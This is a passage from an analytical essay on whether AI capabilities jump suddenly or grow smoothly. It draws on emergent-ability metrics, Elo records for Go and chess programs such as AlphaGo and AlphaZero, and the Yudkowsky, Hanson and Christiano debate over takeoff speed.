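The last column shows an invented case where errors are concentrated in certain phrases. The model spells some 14-letter phrases perfectly and gets only 75% of the letters right in the others, and it improves by learning more phrases. Each extra percentage point of letter accuracy then adds about four points to phrase accuracy. Because this relationship is a straight line, a sudden rise in perfect phrases would require a sudden rise in correct letters.

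Parti is character-blind, so its errors were probably somewhat concentrated. If so, strict scoring explains less of any jump in its lettering than the 14-letter formula suggests. The formula fits character-aware generators better, since Liu and colleagues describe those models' mistakes as more sporadic, but these generators spelled well at small sizes and have no such jump to explain. Liu and colleagues gave no credit for partly correct words, so their scores don't measure how close the misspelled signs were to being correct.

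### Win rates in games

In games, measuring win rate against a fixed opponent similarly makes steady progress in Elo look uneven. As an agent climbs from 400 points behind the opponent to 400 ahead, its score rises from 9% to 91%. The first 100 points of that climb add 6 percentage points, while the middle 100 add 14.

The distortion is mild, though. A climb in win rate from 9% to 91% corresponds to a gain of 800 Elo points. In Jones's experiments with Hex, where strength rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computation, that climb would take 40 times as much computation. In Connect Four, where Neumann and Gros measured 220 points per tenfold increase, it would take more than 4,000 times as much. If the win rate climbed that far while computation only doubled, the jump would be visible in Elo too.

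### Intrinsic performance

In games with no opponent, points may be a poor guide to progress. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of StarPilot, a space shooter in which an agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. The agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. A graph of points against training therefore rises unevenly, even if the agent's skill grows steadily.

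Hilton and colleagues replace the game score with "intrinsic performance", which is the least training compute needed to reach that score by any network in a family of different sizes. The table gives an invented example.

| Computation used | Best score by any network | Intrinsic performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 20 | 8 |

The best score more than triples between the second and third rows, but intrinsic performance only doubles. The first and last columns are identical by definition. Measuring performance this way turns any rising curve of best scores, however jagged, into a straight line, so the line is not evidence that the agents improved smoothly.

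The definition leaves other things open, such as how performance depends on network size and experience separately. Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance *I* roughly follows

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{a}{N^{\mu}} + \frac{b}{E^{\nu}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *E* is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are positive constants. The first term is large when the network is too small, and the second when it has too little experience. The formula fitted results from several video games and a digit-recognition task, although the researchers had to leave out the beginning of training. This regularity is a real finding, but it describes how to trade size against experience and says little about whether skills arrive suddenly.

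Better evidence of smooth improvement comes from two games where Hilton and colleagues found an ordinary measure that followed a similar law. In CoinRun, the agent either collects a coin or gets nothing. If *F* is the number of failures per success, then

$$F \propto I^{-0.40}$$

in the easy version, and the exponent is −0.48 in the hard one. Cutting failures from one for every two successes to one for every 20 therefore takes about 300 times as much computation in the easy version and about 120 times in the hard one. The success rate rises from 67% to 95% over that range. Each attempt is all or nothing, yet the success rate over many attempts improves gradually. The researchers excluded results from early training, when *F* was above one half, so the law doesn't show how the first successes arrived.

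The other game was Dota 2, a battle game that Hilton and colleagues simplified to one-on-one matches. Ratings from a system similar to Elo followed the law except at the highest skill levels.

Without an ordinary measure of this kind, a developer can't use intrinsic performance to predict scores that no agent has reached yet. The developer could estimate that the next agent will have an intrinsic performance of 16, but the table has no score for that value.

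### Thresholds and forecasts

A smoother measure may also miss what people care about. In hide-and-seek, a hider is no worse off when a seeker uses a ramp and nearly gets over the wall. Jason Wei, the lead author of the paper that defined emergent abilities, defends exact match on similar grounds in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary.

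Windows on Theory compares the problem to learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as they approach one metre. Both descriptions are correct, but measuring height is still useful because a coach who sees the jumps improve from 70 to 80 to 90 centimetres can predict success.

The coach can do this only because the height of the hurdle is known. Nobody could have said in advance what probability per letter or average error in predicting text a model needs for a particular practical task. Wei accepted that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it predicted the jump, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His team had found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answers while their test scores stayed near chance, but this didn't let the team predict when the scores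 would rise.

Another risk is choosing the smooth measure in hindsight. In the LessWrong discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, one commenter objected that anyone can find a measure that straightens a known curve, and asked what such measures had successfully predicted. Another replied that partial credit is a natural idea someone might well have chosen beforehand, and expected it to keep giving smooth curves on most tests. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, noted that Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't explained how to predict which measures would jump, or when.

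A later paper by the same lead author, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), supports the critics on this point. It studied five families of language models on multiple-choice tests. On one test, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer was closely related to training computation for about 90% of questions. When that probability was compared only with those of the other listed answers, this was true for about 40%. If the correct answer's probability rises from 1% to 3% while a wrong answer's rises from 1% to 6%, the model improves on the first measure but now gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure based on squared errors in the probabilities, did not restore the relationship.

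Zheng and colleagues came closer to a real forecast, since Elo trends from their small training runs predicted Elo in much larger runs fairly well. But they acknowledge that Elo only ranks agents against one another. One can't tell from a predicted rating of 2,267 in Craftax whether the agent will be able to enter the dungeon.

Some jumps persist under continuous measures, so a strict measure can't fully explain them. Wei found a sharp bend in language models' error when they wrote words in the phonetic alphabet. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a study by Du and colleagues in which abilities appeared once a model's training loss fell to a certain level, even with continuous scoring. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports sharp changes in continuous measures, in errors on single examples, and inside networks during training.

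### The main cases under smoother measures

The table applies this question to the main cases from games, robots and image generators.

| Case | Measure that rose or fell sharply | Smoother measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp use in hide-and-seek | Presence of the strategy | How far agents move ramps | Tried: many curves change over tens of millions of games |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Probe score | The score already gives partial credit | The rise remains |
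| AlphaZero's openings | Probability of a move | Logarithm of the odds | Not part of the published comparison |
| Critical depth in robots | Time near the goal | Share of attempts that reach the goal | Tried with a different learning method: shows progress that time near the goal misses |
| Parti's lettering | A few signs, right or wrong | Share of letters right | Not part of the published comparison |
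| Spelling by T5 encoders | Share of words right | Share of letters right | Not part of the published comparison |
| Small blue triangles | Product of three probabilities | Average of the three | Tried: looks smoother, but colour still improves late |
| Mouse and cheese | Regret | Regret is already continuous | The drops remain |
| BAGEL's editing | Test score | The score already gives partial credit | The rise remains |

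AlphaZero's probe scores are based on squared error, so a slightly better estimate of king safety always gets a slightly higher score. The rise after 32,000 steps therefore can't come from all-or-nothing scoring. It is less clear whether the metric explains the jump in opening moves. A network turns an internal score for each move into a probability, and a steady increase in that score gives an S-shaped probability curve, just as a steady increase in Elo does. The combined probability of Black's four standard replies rose from 20% to 80%, which is a 16-fold increase in the odds, from 1/4 to 4. Plotting the logarithm of the odds would show whether they were already rising during the flat period.

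For the small blue triangle, Okawa and colleagues tried the smoother measure themselves and called the apparent progress deceptive because colour still lagged. Park and colleagues avoided both averaging and multiplying by plotting colour accuracy against size accuracy. For a combination the model had never seen, the line first moved towards a similar training example and then turned sharply towards the right answer. At about the time of the turn, the researchers first became able to produce the new combination by changing the network's activations. The sharp turn in their experiment therefore doesn't depend on combining two skills into one score.

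The choice of smoother measure matters a lot in the robot experiments. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues' humanoid showed progress when measured by how often it reached its goal, but not when measured by how much time it spent near the goal. In a maze, researchers could also give credit for getting closer to the goal. Distance along the route would be a better measure for this than straight-line distance, which would reward a robot for walking up to the wall and getting stuck there.

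Changing the measure would not remove a jump caused by a hard limit on what a network can compute. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that transformers can solve only if they have a minimum number of layers, and presents this requirement as a strong argument against the idea that emergence is a mirage. The robots' critical depths are probably not limits of this kind, because other training methods lowered them.

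The obvious smoother measure of ramp use is the share of games in which a seeker gets over the wall. CoinRun suggests that such a share can rise gradually once successes are common, but it is zero until the first success, so it can't be used to predict when ramp use will appear. Researchers could instead record how close seekers bring a ramp to the fort. But seekers got no reward for moving a ramp halfway, so that measure might also have stayed flat until the first seekers got in.

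## The historical record: did game-playing programs jump ahead of their trend?

People have rated chess and Go programs for decades, so both games are good places to look for jumps in performance over calendar time, the axis that matters for takeoff.

### Measuring a jump in years

The method in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) compares each new record with the date on which the old trend would have reached it. If the last record was *R*<sub>0</sub> at time *t*<sub>0</sub>, progress was running at *r* units a year, and a new record *R*<sub>1</sub> arrives at time *t*<sub>1</sub>, the discontinuity in years is

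$$D = \frac{R_1-R_0}{r}-(t_1-t_0)$$

Suppose a record had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts discontinuities of more than ten years and describes those of more than 100 years as large.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from bridges to explosives. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years' progress, and 15 had a large one. It deliberately picked areas where it expected jumps, so these figures are only a loose upper limit for technology in general.

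The result can depend on which trend is used. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the percentage growth rate also rises.

### Go ratings before and after AlphaGo

In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional at the full-sized game. AlphaGo had a policy network, which suggested moves, and a value network, which estimated who would win. It combined them with a search that also used rollouts, which are quick games played to the end.

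Silver, Huang and colleagues compared AlphaGo with the latest versions of older programs in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), allowing each program five seconds a move. The ratings of the last three programs in the table come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. The version that beat Fan Hui scores 3,140 on one paper's scale and 3,144 on the other's, so the two scales match closely.

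| Program | Date | Hardware during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | Tested for the 2016 paper | 1 CPU | 431 |
| Fuego | Tested for the 2016 paper | 16 CPUs | 1,148 |
| Pachi | Tested for the 2016 paper | 16 CPUs | 1,298 |
| Zen | Tested for the 2016 paper | 8 CPUs | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | Tested for the 2016 paper | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 2015 | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
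| AlphaGo Fan (distributed) | October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

CPUs are ordinary processors, GPUs are graphics chips that also work well for neural networks, and TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

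### How many years ahead was AlphaGo?

computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* collects games between leading programs and people of known strength. At the end of 1997, the best program, Handtalk, played at about 6 kyu. Crazy Stone was graded 6 dan in 2015. Go players work down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu and then up through the amateur dan grades, so Crazy Stone was 11 grades higher. The old rate of progress was therefore 0.61 grades a year over 18 years.

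GnuGo's grade was 5 kyu, ten below Crazy Stone's, and its rating was 1,498 points lower, so a grade was worth about 150 points on average. The old trend was therefore about 91.5 Elo points a year. AlphaGo on a single machine was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone, which gives

$$\frac{961}{91.5}\approx 10.5\ \text{years}$$

with nothing to subtract for elapsed time, because Silver and colleagues tested the programs together.

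The jump is smaller when measured in grades, because grades are further apart in Elo among strong players. Silver and colleagues put the gap between amateur dan grades at about 230 Elo points. By that conversion, AlphaGo was 4.2 grades ahead, or 6.8 years of progress at the old rate.

The jump looks much larger when measured against a more recent trend. Zen had already reached 5 dan by 2011, so the best programs had gained only about one grade in the four years before AlphaGo. The table combines these choices.

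| Earlier trend | AlphaGo version | Years ahead, in Elo | Years ahead, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2015 | Single machine | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| 1997–2015 | Distributed | 13.2 | 8.6 |
| 2011–2015 | Single machine | 25.7 | 16.7 |
| 2011–2015 | Distributed | 32.3 | 21.1 |

Half of the 1997–2015 results exceed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and every result based on the later trend is well above it. The data are also rough, because Handtalk's grade comes from three games with large handicaps and the figures on computer-go.info, according to the site itself, mix different rating systems and very different hardware.

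Handicaps provide another check. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones, and each stone offsets a gap of roughly one grade. Okun (2017), in *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*, reports that AlphaGo Fan could give Zen or Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap. Four stones amount to about 6.5 years of progress at the 1997–2015 rate, somewhat less than the 8.6 years in the table.

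Comparing AlphaGo with typical programs instead of the best one would exaggerate the jump. The five older programs in the tournament had an average rating of 1,339, which is 590 points below Crazy Stone. Starting from that average would add more than six years to the Elo results, but Crazy Stone had already made that progress.

Many people in the field expected a program to need at least another decade to beat a professional. The long-run Elo trend supports a similar estimate, since Crazy Stone was 979 points behind Fan Hui, or nearly 11 years of progress at that rate. But in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the rate of progress at the time and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was only about a year too early. He presumably used a steeper trend, because Go programs had improved quickly after 2006, when a new kind of tree search let them make good use of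 faster computers.

### Hardware, spending and combined advances

Part of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware. Going from one machine to the distributed version added 250 Elo points, or 2.7 years of progress at the long-run rate. With the least hardware DeepMind tested, and only two seconds a move, AlphaGo's rating was around 2,200, which is about 270 points, or three years of progress, above Crazy Stone. The comparison is imperfect, because Crazy Stone had five seconds a move and might also have improved with more processors.

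DeepMind also spent more on training and staff. It trained the networks on 50 GPUs for about a month in total, starting with 30 million positions from human games. Its team of 15 to 20 people was much larger than the teams behind earlier Go programs.

The extra spending brought forward the date when a program beat the world champion, so a forecast of that date should include it. An analysis of whether the algorithms suddenly improved should try to remove its effect, and would probably then find a jump equal to well under ten years of progress on the long-run trend.

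AlphaGo also combined several advances in one release. Without the value network, the single-machine version had a rating of 2,416, about halfway between Crazy Stone and the full program. If DeepMind had released that version first, the record would have risen in two steps, each equal to a little over five years of progress at the earlier rate, and neither would have passed the ten-year threshold.

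Other teams were also using deep neural networks for Go, which programmers had begun doing in late 2014. Facebook's program darkforest gained two or three grades within months and reached 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Even without AlphaGo, the best Go programs would probably have started to improve faster than before.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

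Between October 2015 and October 2017, the best rating rose from Crazy Stone's 1,929 to AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, a gain that would have taken about 36 years at the long-run rate. That rate predicted progress poorly once AlphaGo had appeared. AlphaGo Master was 11 years ahead of the pre-AlphaGo trend in January 2017, but AlphaGo Lee had already gained about 600 points in five months. At that pace, the next ten months would have added 1,200 points, slightly more than the 1,119 that Master gained.

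More powerful hardware during play can't explain the later gains. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows that the rated power of the chips fell from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee, and to far less for Master and Zero. In a separate test of design changes, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around another 600. Each change was worth more than six years of progress at the old rate.

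AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play. In its first run, it overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after three days. Silver and colleagues report that learning "progressed smoothly throughout training" in that run. The version in the table had a larger network and trained for 40 days. Because the historical record shows a whole run as a single point, it can show a jump even when progress during training was smooth.

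### AlphaZero and chess

Chess has a longer and more regular record than Go. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has programs play each other on standard computers. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best rating on the SSDF list rose from 1,631 in 1984, when the list begins, to 2,902 in 2006, a gain of about 58 points a year.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more ahead of trend in the SSDF record between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was four years ahead of trend. It is apparently the same jump that AI Impacts elsewhere dates to 2007 and puts at a little over five years. It came partly from better software and partly from SSDF's switch to faster computers.

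AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish, a leading conventional program, looks much more dramatic in training time than in rating points. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, and

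$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.64}{0.36}\approx 100\ \text{points}$$

At 58 points a year, AlphaZero's 100-point lead is 1.7 years of progress. The version of Stockfish it played had won a major computer tournament in 2016, roughly a year earlier, so AlphaZero was less than a year ahead of the trend. In another 1,200 games from popular human openings, AlphaZero scored 61%, a lead of 78 points.

The match conditions probably favoured AlphaZero. *truth from zero* (2017) notes that Stockfish played without its usual opening book and endgame tables, and had to spend a fixed minute on every move. But Silver and colleagues point out that frequent draws in top-level chess compress Elo differences, so 100 points may understate AlphaZero's advantage. The SSDF rate is based partly on weaker programs that draw less often, so it may be too high a standard for comparison.

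The same algorithm did far better at shogi, or Japanese chess, scoring 91% against the champion program Elmo, a lead of about 400 rating points. That lead can't be converted into years of progress without a rating trend for shogi programs, but it shows that one method can make a small advance in one game and a large one in another.

The four-hour figure also excludes most of the work behind AlphaZero. During training, 5,000 TPUs generated its games and another 64 trained the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running one chip continuously for more than two years. The algorithm was adapted from AlphaGo Zero's, which built on years of research into Go, neural networks and tree search. AlphaZero's most novel feature was that it needed no chess knowledge beyond the rules, whereas Stockfish used methods that human experts had refined for decades.

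Other chess programs soon caught up. DeepMind's chart put AlphaZero's rating just below 3,500 in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), while the top program on the SSDF rating list reached 3,529 in 2019 and 3,558 in 2020. These ratings use different scales, so they don't show exactly when a program overtook AlphaZero. In 2020, Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network too, using a small one to evaluate positions within their existing search.

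### Crossing the range of human ability

AI Impacts also asked how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. This is a question about speed, but it helps put AlphaGo's jump in context.

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from a rating of around 800 in 1957 to exceeding the highest human rating in 2006. Most people date superhuman chess to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts points out that winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Deep Blue was also a custom-built machine, while SSDF tests programs on standard computers, so the milestone falls in 1997 or 2006 depending on the choice of hardware and test.

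Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from beginner level to superhuman play. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987, and dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Programs spent most of that time below professional level, then went from strong amateur to better than any human in about two years.

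Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that AI took about 21 years to progress from beginner to high professional level at the video game, reaching that level with DeepMind's AlphaStar in 2018. The end point is less certain than in chess or Go, because part of AlphaStar's advantage may have come from giving commands faster than a person can.

### Stratego and Generals.io

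More recent records come from games with hidden information. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an opposing piece is only when it fights. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three on the online platform Gravon in 2022. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, says in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that he had never before seen a program come close to beating an experienced player in a match.

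Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues then built Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. Its score of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, although randomness in the game can make such leads look smaller than they are.

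Adjusting for spending makes Ataraxos's advance larger, the opposite of its effect on AlphaGo's. The main training run for Ataraxos used 16 GPUs for a week, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the run's computing cost was about 1/500 of the earlier effort's, and that it needed about 1/30 as many self-play games. But the game has had only two strong programs, so there is no earlier trend from which to calculate a discontinuity in years.

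Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand their territory and try to capture a hidden enemy base. In 2025, the best learning program, zero v3, reached the top 25 players and won 54.8% of its games against Human.exe, the strongest program with hand-written rules, a lead of about 34 Elo points. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a new agent trained for seven days on four GPUs. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month test, and it won 189 games and lost 67 against the player widely considered the best ever.

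The new agent also beat zero v3 by 22 games to 1, and its only loss came from a connection failure. Counting that loss, its lead was nearly 540 points, about 16 times zero v3's lead over Human.exe. Because they played only 23 games, the true win rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, which would still mean a lead of about 240 points.

Straka and colleagues' simulator helped make this possible. On one GPU, it ran about 4,900 times as fast as the previous simulator did on a 64-thread processor, so the agent could practise far more. Few research groups had worked on Generals.io before, which made it easier for one team with better tools to improve on the record by a large margin in one step.

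## From these cases to takeoff: the arguments for and against

In the debate about takeoff, some people argue that AI progress looks smooth once researchers measure it well. Others accept that individual abilities jump, but expect the jumps to average out because AI systems have so many abilities. Those who expect a discontinuous takeoff argue that sudden jumps are normal in learning systems, so general AI will probably bring one too.

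Paul Christiano, who defines a slow takeoff by the growth of world output, said in 2021 that the sudden gains people had noticed in language models seemed to be mostly artifacts of how they measured them. Measurement may explain some jumps, but AlphaZero's probe scores and BAGEL's editing score give partial credit and still rose steeply. The harder questions are whether jumps average out, and whether jumps in games are a good guide to general AI.

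According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky held an early round of this debate in 2008. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry had, with many people building on one another's inventions over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought that one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else, a scenario both men called "foom".

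### AlphaGo Zero as evidence

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published that October, as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had doubted that an AI's basic design matters much compared with accumulated knowledge of a subject and specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. One laboratory had also pulled far ahead of everyone else. Within two years, Go programs had gone from having no real chance against professionals to being far better than them, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted such fast progress and would have lost money betting against it.

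Hanson replied that the question was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. Computer scientists already had many simple tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. He argued that most practical problems need complicated combinations of such tools and that managing the complexity is the hard part, so one more good tool was little evidence either way. He added that, at past rates of progress averaged over all subjects, human-level AI might take centuries.

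That estimate now looks far too long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI as surpassing human-level performance and outpacing the benchmarks meant to measure it. Later evidence also counts against Hanson's view that broad ability needs many specialised parts. In the discussion after his reply, one participant said it would be evidence for Yudkowsky if AI systems became steadily more capable without becoming more complex. Developers have since used one type of network, the transformer, for language, images and chess.

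But a design can be general without bringing sudden progress. BAGEL handles several kinds of task in one network, yet some of its abilities needed 20 times as much training as others to mature. The kind of lead that impressed Yudkowsky also did not last in chess, where other programs soon caught up with AlphaZero.

AI Impacts considers a stronger version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which intelligence has a simple core. In this version, playing Go might already use nearly all the kinds of thinking that a large class of intellectual work requires, so whoever found the missing piece would make a huge advance in one step. AI Impacts finds this argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities have been rare. The claim that they are rare is harder to defend after its later survey, in which about half of the trends contained a discontinuity, though AI Impacts had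 picked areas where it expected them.

### Christiano's case for continuity

Christiano reaches a conclusion closer to Hanson's without assuming that AI needs many specialised parts. He argued in 2018 that developers try to make AI as useful as possible at every stage, so before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already have transformed the economy.

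Human evolution seems to contradict this, because humans are close relatives of chimpanzees but have had a vastly larger effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology. He argues that a quality can change abruptly when nobody is trying to improve it, but AI developers will be trying to improve usefulness directly. AI Impacts makes a similar point, and adds that humans may owe much of their success to sharing innovations through language rather than to greater individual intelligence.

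Yudkowsky objects that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have far less than 95% of the effect. He argues that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI methods and still broke the trend in Go. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. Similarly, a small increase in an AI's ability could take it from depending on human researchers to improving by itself.

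Christiano expects AI to pass such a threshold well before takeoff, while it still improves itself much more slowly than people improve it. AI-driven research would then speed up gradually until it overtook human research. The chain-reaction example shows that a smooth cause can have an explosive effect, but it doesn't show how quickly AI research will cross the threshold.

The two also disagreed about how far AlphaGo and its successors had broken the trend. In 2021 Christiano put Go's earlier rate of progress at about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so 16 years of progress had taken five years, putting it 11 years ahead of schedule. After adjusting for hardware and other factors, he settled on about ten years ahead, up from about six earlier in the conversation. At the long-run rate of 91.5 points a year, calculated from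 amateur grades, the same gain would be 30 years ahead of schedule.

Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen the measure in hindsight to make Go look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of past progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That answers Yudkowsky's worry, but the choice of trend still changes the result by a factor of three.

People's surprise is another possible measure. Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. A reader found that the forecasting platforms Good Judgment Open and Metaculus had put the chance at 65% and 64% just before the match. However, DeepMind had announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui in January 2016, so the forecasters had already seen the biggest surprise.

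AI Impacts has said it would expect more discontinuities around general AI if recent AI progress included at least one substantial jump on a measure that people had already worked to improve. Go seems to qualify, since programmers had spent decades on it. But AI Impacts notes that a single jump among many areas of AI would raise the odds only a little, and would not show where to expect the next one. The approach that transformed Go put AlphaZero less than a year ahead of the trend in chess.

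### Hide-and-seek and image generators in the debate

Hardly anyone seems to have used the hide-and-seek experiment in this argument. OpenAI suggested that agents adapting to one another might one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behaviour. Quanta Magazine (2019) presented the experiment as a possible route to AI that solves open-ended, real-world problems, and quoted Danny Lange of the games company Unity Technologies, who wondered whether such agents would invent a ladder. These claims are about what self-play might eventually achieve, not how suddenly it would happen. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano also say little about image generators in their main exchanges, which are mostly about Go, chess, language models, human evolution and older technologies.

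Hide-and-seek does bear on one of Christiano's assumptions. In the forum discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, one contributor considers two possible reasons why other animals lack even the beginnings of culture. Evolution may have overlooked a change that would have been useful all along. If so, AI developers who look for usefulness would probably find the equivalent change early, and progress would be continuous. Alternatively, culture may be nearly useless to an animal until its other abilities are close to human. Developers could then see little benefit from a similar ability in AI until its other abilities were in place, and a large benefit after that.

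In hide-and-seek, the seekers gained nothing from ramps until the hiders built forts. Optimising for a goal therefore doesn't guarantee that each ability serving it will grow smoothly. But Christiano's claim is about overall usefulness, and hide-and-seek can't test that because one team's gain is always the other's loss. AlphaZero's playing strength would be a better test, but the published ratings begin at 32,000 training steps, after much of the early change.

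### When sudden abilities average out

Suppose an AI system can acquire 100 abilities, each of which switches on completely at its own level of training computation. If these thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale across a 10,000-fold range of computation, each tenfold increase adds 25 abilities, and each doubling adds seven or eight. Each ability appears abruptly, but the total number rises almost linearly with the logarithm of computation.

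Random thresholds across the same range would make little difference. The number of abilities that a tenfold increase adds would then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100\times 0.25\times 0.75}\approx 4.3$$

so about two times in three it would be between 21 and 29.

The result changes if the abilities depend on one another. Suppose the thresholds are the same, except that 60 of the 100 abilities also need a shared prerequisite, which the system acquires only at 1,000 times the starting computation.

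| Training computation | Abilities if all are independent | Abilities if 60 share a prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the start | 25 | 10 |
| 100 times | 50 | 20 |
| Just under 1,000 times | 75 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 75 | 75 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 100 |

At 1,000 times the starting computation, 45 abilities that lacked only the prerequisite appear together. At the previous rate of ten abilities per tenfold increase in computation, gaining them would have taken another 4.5 tenfold increases. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the jump equals about seven and a half years of progress.

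The same is true of abilities that improve by degrees. Suppose that *n* abilities each improve by an uncertain amount with standard deviation *σ*, and that the correlation between any two is *ρ*. The standard deviation of the average improvement is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n}+\rho}$$

If each ability has a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of 100 independent abilities has a standard deviation of 0.1*σ*. If the abilities have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, it is 0.46*σ*, and measuring 10,000 abilities instead of 100 would lower it only to 0.45*σ*. Averaging therefore smooths out jumps that happen for unrelated reasons, but it can't remove jumps from a cause that affects most abilities at once.

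### Shared prerequisites in chess and in broader systems

Many of AlphaZero's chess concepts became easier to read from the network at around the same time, about when it adopted the standard openings. The obvious candidate for a shared prerequisite is the value of the pieces, which the network began to learn earlier. One could test this by training a network that starts with the piece values and checking whether the other concepts appear sooner.

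The cluster may also be partly an illusion. Many chess concepts overlap, so a single change in how the network represents a position could raise dozens of probe scores. Some changes were also quite spread out. For example, the score for Stockfish's overall assessment climbed over an eightfold increase in training.

A prerequisite matters more when more abilities depend on it. An image generator's access to letters affects nearly every word it writes but has little effect on how well it draws a stomach, so even a very abrupt improvement in spelling would hardly change a broad measure of image quality. In chess, by contrast, knowing the values of the pieces affects almost everything an agent does, because every part of the game serves the same goal.

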